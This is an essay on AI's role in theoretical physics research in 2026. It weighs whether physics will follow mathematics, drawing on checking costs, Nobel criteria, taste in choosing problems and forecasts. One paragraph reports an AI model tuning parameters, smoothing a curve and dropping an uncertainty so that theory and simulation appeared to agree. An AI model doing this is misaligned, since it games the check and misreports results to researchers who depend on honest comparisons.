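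Nobody seems to have tried this on quantum gravity, so we can only infer what would happen. Much depends on which theories the machine can search. *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021) notes that the space of possible theories has no order that would let a machine explore it step by step. It suggests starting with a family called cubic matrix models, which includes general relativity and some versions of string theory. A failed search there would show little about theories outside the family. Language models can search more widely, but they are trained on the same papers physicists read and may reproduce their assumptions, so a thousand failed searches by similar models could be little more informative than one.

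Any alternative to string theory that a search finds would also need checking, because it counts only if it is consistent and fits the data. Physicists have not settled whether Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity can be repaired. If it can, it would weaken the claim that string theory is the only quantum theory of gravity, but not the claim that string theory is the only one that unifies gravity with the other forces.

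Dawid argues that his account gives physicists a reason to pursue rival theories, not to suppress them. *No alternative to proliferation* (Oriti, 2017) goes further, arguing that physicists should deliberately develop rivals when tests are scarce. Few people can risk spending a career on a theory they think is probably wrong, but a machine could work on many such theories. It could also try to prove that a whole class of theories is inconsistent, as physicists did in ten dimensions. Such a proof would be better evidence than any number of failed searches for alternatives.

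## The argument for putting theoretical physics with mathematics

Forecasters who expect AI to make its first major discoveries in mathematics often put theoretical physics in the same group. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. AI makes major discoveries first in fields where results are cheap to check.
2. Mathematics is one of those fields.
3. Most work in theoretical physics is cheap to check in the same way.
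4. The discoveries that physicists consider major are of this cheaply checked kind.

If all four premises hold, theoretical physics belongs with mathematics. The third is about physicists' everyday work, and the fourth is about their best results. If the third held without the fourth, AI would produce many correct physics calculations but no major discovery, which is roughly the situation in 2026.

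### AI's record in mathematics

Events in 2026 strongly supported the first two premises. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of a 1946 conjecture in geometry, which Burtsev and colleagues described in June as perhaps the first major mathematical result produced by a machine. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

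In November, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another central conjecture, about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had treated that conjecture as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s.

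Mathematics also fits the second premise well. Lean's main library already defines the Riemann zeta function, so the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. According to Huxiu, the proof is about 17 million lines of code and a computer checked them all, so nobody has to read them to know that the hypothesis is true.

Nobody has to understand a proof that has a Lean certificate, either. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson said that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, couldn't read the paper without help from AI. The paper had a Lean certificate, but some of the 372 results did not, and somebody still has to read those.

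The first premise is harder to test, because mathematics has another advantage besides cheap checks. It has long lists of famous, precisely stated problems, so AI companies knew what to aim at. One of AI's best-known discoveries also came earlier, in a laboratory science. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but experimenters had already published more than a hundred thousand, which DeepMind could use to train and test its program. The premise still holds if we count an archive of old experiments as a cheap check. Counting it that way helps the case for physics, since physicists have large archives too.

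### What physicists use AI for

Some of the mathematical results came from physics. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) describes an AI proof that rules out a class of quantum computing speedups that most researchers already doubted. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with speeds that grow without limit. In a real fluid, the equations would stop applying first, because fluids are made of molecules. Both proofs are major results in mathematics, but neither changed what physicists expect to observe.

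Physicists mostly report using AI in their daily work for calculations, code and literature searches. Kagan-Kans collected several examples. A Turkish physicist said that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his PhD thesis in ten hours; the original had taken him a year and 500 pages of algebra. Juan Maldacena, an eminent theorist, uses OpenAI's models to search the literature and do some calculations, and says more and more physicists find AI helpful with calculations that used to be too long. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Andreas Karch gives GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers every day to check for mistakes, and it returns comments on nearly all of them. A postdoc at Virginia Tech told APS News (2026) that AI turns a four- or five-hour coding task into a chat of 10 to 15 minutes.

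In several of these cases it was easy to tell whether the AI was right, because the thesis already had an answer, Karch knows his own papers, and a programmer can run the code. This supports the third premise for calculations. But Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in the process. Before that, physicists have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something they can calculate. While collecting problems for their benchmark, Chandra's group noticed that quantum field theory naturally provides many hard calculations with checkable answers, and that some other areas do not.

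Approximations are one reason for the difference. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes how physicists calculate the properties of materials. They can solve the exact equation only for hydrogen, so for most materials they use an approximation called density functional theory. About a decade ago, a large comparison found that independently written programs for these calculations agree to within a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. But standard versions of the theory underestimate the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a semiconductor. For silicon they give roughly 0.6 electronvolts, but the measured value is about 1.1. A second program that uses the same approximation will reproduce this error, so comparing the two programs won't reveal it.

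An AI can also make a good check unreliable. During his calculation in December 2025, Schwartz asked Claude Opus 4.5 for plots comparing the theory with a simulation. The two agreed very well, partly because Claude had adjusted parameters to make them match. It had also smoothed a curve and dropped one source of uncertainty because it looked too large. Newer models may do this less, but the comparison is a useful check only if whoever makes it isn't free to adjust the theory as well.

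The third premise holds least well for new theories. Daniel Harlow of MIT, whom Huxiu cites, says nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for a theory of quantum gravity, because it is unclear what the rules would be. Oppenheim thinks physics has nothing like Lean for checking new theories and expects more false alarms as a result.

### The cost of attention

Even a quick check takes an expert some time, and there is now much more to check. According to Huxiu, the high-energy theory section of arXiv received about 30 percent more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous twenty years, the largest annual increase was 8 percent.

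*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports a smaller rise of 20.3 percent for January to August, or 1,030 extra papers, which is an increase from about 21 papers a day to about 25. Its count includes papers cross-listed from other sections. If both figures came from the same count, submissions in September and October would have to be nearly 70 percent higher than a year earlier. Some acceleration is plausible because GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, but different ways of counting probably explain part of the gap.

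Nee and colleagues found that the number of papers grew by 33.5 percent in mathematics and 30.2 percent in quantum physics, but by 2.6 percent in experimental nuclear physics. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, although the counts can't prove it. In mathematics, the number of authors with at least ten papers in eight months rose by 170 percent.

Schwartz thinks many of the new physics papers are badly written but probably scientifically solid. Nobody has time to read them all and check. Aaronson compares this to an endless buffet, where even excellent food is no use to someone who is full.

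Schwartz's project shows why faster models don't eliminate the time needed for checking. It took two weeks instead of the usual year. If Claude's first draft had appeared instantly instead of after three days, the project would still have taken about eleven days, mostly because Schwartz had to find the errors. By October he was running about twenty sessions at once, each on a different problem and with 10 to 20 agents. If he divided an eight-hour day equally among the problems, each would get 24 minutes of his attention.

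AI can take over some of the checking, as it does for Karch. Oppenheim, who used Claude agents to review the recent quantum gravity paper, would like the researchers behind each approach to publish a list of its known obstacles. Agents could then compare every new paper with that list. An expert would still have to decide whether a paper had overcome an obstacle, but could skip papers that didn't mention the obstacle.

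Fewer people may also be able to make that judgment. Theorists have traditionally learned their subject by calculating, and Karch doesn't see how students can skip that step and still understand the concepts. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their fifty problems would have made good first research projects until recently, but that supervisors should now set them only as exercises. Suvrat Raju, one of the benchmark's coordinators, has stopped taking PhD students until it is clearer what their careers would look like.

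Physicists are also becoming more secretive, which could delay criticism. Karch says anyone who hears a good idea can now set agents to work on it. For the same reason, the astrophysicist Janna Levin gives few details of her current project in Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*, a translation of a New York Times article.

### Which discoveries count as major

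The fourth premise depends on what "major" means. The Nobel Prize in Physics is an imperfect but public record of what physicists value most, and theorists have usually had to wait for evidence from nature before winning it:

| Theorists | Result | Proposed | Key evidence | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Yang | The weak nuclear force may distinguish left from right | 1956 | 1957 | 1957 |
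| Glashow, Salam and Weinberg | One theory covers the weak and electromagnetic forces | 1961–68 | 1973 | 1979 |
| Kobayashi and Maskawa | Six kinds of quark would explain a difference between matter and antimatter | 1973 | 2001 | 2008 |
| Englert and Higgs | A field gives particles mass | 1964 | 2012 | 2013 |

In these cases, the Nobel Prize followed within seven years of the evidence. Getting the evidence took anywhere from a few months to 48 years, and faster calculation would have shortened little of that. The citation for Einstein's 1921 prize singled out his law of the photoelectric effect, which experimenters had confirmed, and did not mention relativity.

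Roger Penrose's half of the 2020 prize fits this rule poorly, because he won it for a theorem. In 1965 he considered a star that has collapsed so far that even outgoing light is pulled back in. He proved that general relativity then leads to a singularity, where the theory breaks down, as long as energy is never negative and a few other conditions hold. The paper is three pages long, and anyone with the right training can check the proof without an experiment. Nobody has observed a singularity, and if general relativity is right, it can't be done from outside a black hole.

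Still, Penrose waited 55 years for the Nobel Prize. The committee honoured him for showing that black holes are a robust prediction of general relativity, which was worth a prize because the theory had passed its tests and black holes had turned out to exist. By 2020 physicists had detected gravitational waves from merging black holes, and the other half of the prize went to Reinhard Genzel and Andrea Ghez, who had tracked stars orbiting an invisible object of about four million solar masses at the centre of our galaxy.

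Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman are a similar case. In the early 1970s they showed that the theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces gives finite answers, a result that people can also check on paper. They won the Nobel Prize in 1999, after colliders had produced particles that the theory needed, including a top quark close to the mass that calculations had indicated.

Giorgio Parisi's share of the 2021 prize is a better exception. The committee honoured a much wider body of work on disordered systems, but the central result was his 1979 solution of a simplified model of a disordered magnet. Mathematicians had proved the solution correct by the time of the award. Experiments had not fully settled whether real magnets of this kind behave as it suggests, and physicists still disagree about this.

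So an AI could do Nobel-level work without new experiments, either by proving something important about a theory that experiments already support or by explaining existing measurements. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity, which experimenters had been measuring since 1911, and they could compare much of their theory with published data. High-temperature superconductors, discovered in 1986, still have no accepted explanation. An AI could test a proposed one against forty years of measurements, though several existing proposals already fit some of the data.

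The Nobel Prize may also be too strict a standard. In 2012 the first Fundamental Physics Prizes, worth three million dollars each, went to nine people, including Maldacena, Witten and Nathan Seiberg, mostly for work that no experiment had tested. Maldacena's best-known proposal is that a world with gravity can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on its distant boundary. His paper on it is the most cited in theoretical physics. The proposal is unproven, but theorists believe it because very many calculations on the two sides agree. AI agents could do such calculations quickly, so an AI might propose a new equivalence and collect convincing evidence for it within months.

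The fourth premise is therefore mostly false if "major" means the Nobel Prize, and partly true if it means what theorists themselves admire.

### Choosing the question

Agents can already do nearly any concrete calculation, but they haven't yet made a breakthrough in physics. Chandra and colleagues think the difficulty lies in choosing problems. A physicist's first question often turns out to be too hard, and a good researcher then finds a simpler one that is just as interesting. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at this. Agents also lack taste. When asked for new problems, they concentrated on details that people might find uninteresting. The researchers add that they can't quantify these impressions, that others may have had different experiences, and that none of this predicts what later models will do.

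People at AI companies have made similar points. In StationLM's *Doing Vibe Physics*, OpenAI's Alexandru Lupsasca says the hardest part of being a scientist is knowing the right question, and that the two big things the models lack are creativity and verification. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a meeting covered by Physics World, argued that language models give the consensus answer to a hard question, while physicists do their best work when they give a different one.

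AI didn't need much taste to succeed in mathematics, because people had long ago chosen problems such as the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem and written down exactly what would count as a solution. Physics has famous questions too, such as what dark matter is, but nobody has stated them precisely enough for a program to check an answer. Someone must first turn the question into a specific theory that makes definite predictions, which takes the judgment that Chandra and colleagues find missing. Claude solved one problem in days after von Hippel had stated it precisely.

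Models may well learn taste. The literature records which questions physicists asked and which ones proved fruitful, and a model could train on that. Herzog's short paper on three-dimensional theories, which answers a question that Claude proposed, is already a hint of progress. Learning from the literature is risky, however, because physicists also cite what is fashionable. For example, their papers on the 750 GeV excess collected thousands of citations, although the particle did not exist.

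### Forecasts

Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, has made two of the clearest forecasts. In his talk *Human Level AI by 2030?*, at CERN in June 2024, he argued that AI could plausibly be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. In January 2026 he went further, telling Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years, and would write papers as good as Witten's with little help. Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, was sceptical and thought AI was making people worse at physics.

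Neither forecast is due yet. Kaplan's optimism looks justified for calculations, because agents have matched specialists years before his first deadline. There is little evidence either way for other kinds of work. The second forecast will also be hard to judge, because physicists have no objective measure of a paper's quality, as von Hippel notes in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026). He adds that even if AI wrote papers as good as Witten's, universities would not simply dismiss their theorists, because hiring depends on grants, fashions and rules as well as on output.

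More cautious forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve. In *AI in math and theoretical physics* (March 2025), Michael Douglas expected systems that make mathematical discoveries by themselves to become truly useful in the next few years, and it took about a year and a half. Raju told the New York Times that when he began collecting problems in spring 2026, he expected most of them to be too hard for AI. By September the leading models could solve about 60 percent, and a month later Astra had solved all but one. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists behind the gluon result, was unimpressed by his first experiments with ChatGPT, according to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

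Schwartz's forecast for the next stage is bolder. He told Kagan-Kans in October that by summer 2027 AI would take most of the creative steps by itself and write whole papers, and that a year later people would no longer understand what it was doing. Maldacena doesn't mind who creates knowledge, as long as people can still understand it. Raju expects AI to keep doing the calculations and people to keep doing the thinking for at least a few months, and won't guess beyond that.

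Some physicists Aaronson knows put physics 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. By that estimate, the first major discovery in physics should arrive between November 2026 and May 2027 if we count from the geometry result of May 2026, or between March and September 2027 if we count from Navier–Stokes. The estimate assumes that physics is on the same path as mathematics and started later. That seems reasonable for calculations and proofs, but a lack of good checks will not necessarily go away with time.

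Several of the most confident forecasters work for companies that sell these models or receive free computing from them. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, which has given Schwartz extra computing. Their predictions should be treated with caution, although people without such ties have so far been wrong more often, usually by underestimating the models.

### Three ways to classify physics

Burtsev and colleagues group theoretical physics with mathematics because neither needs a laboratory. Schwartz's forecast implies much the same grouping, with a delay of about a year.

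Others object to grouping theoretical physics with mathematics because a physical theory can be consistent and still be wrong. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told the New York Times that theories have to be tested against nature. Those tests may take a long time. Wolchover reports that governments will not formally approve CERN's next collider, a 91-kilometre ring, before 2028, and that an American muon collider would take about 30 years and cost 10 to 20 billion dollars. Kaplan responds that AI will be building the colliders in ten years. That might shorten construction, but governments would still have to pay for the colliders, which might still not be powerful enough to produce the particles.

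A third option is to divide physics by type of problem, as Fleming and colleagues partly do by singling out formal theory. This division fits the evidence from 2026 better than the other two options. The nine-loop amplitude and the Yang–Mills proof came within months of the big results in mathematics, and people could verify both without new data. Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity came from an equally strong model but ran into objections within days.

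A question can move from one type to another. The mass gap became a question for mathematics once Yang–Mills theory had a precise definition. A new experiment can have a similar effect, because anyone can then test a theory against its published data. The question of what dark matter is made of could move in this way if a detector recorded some.
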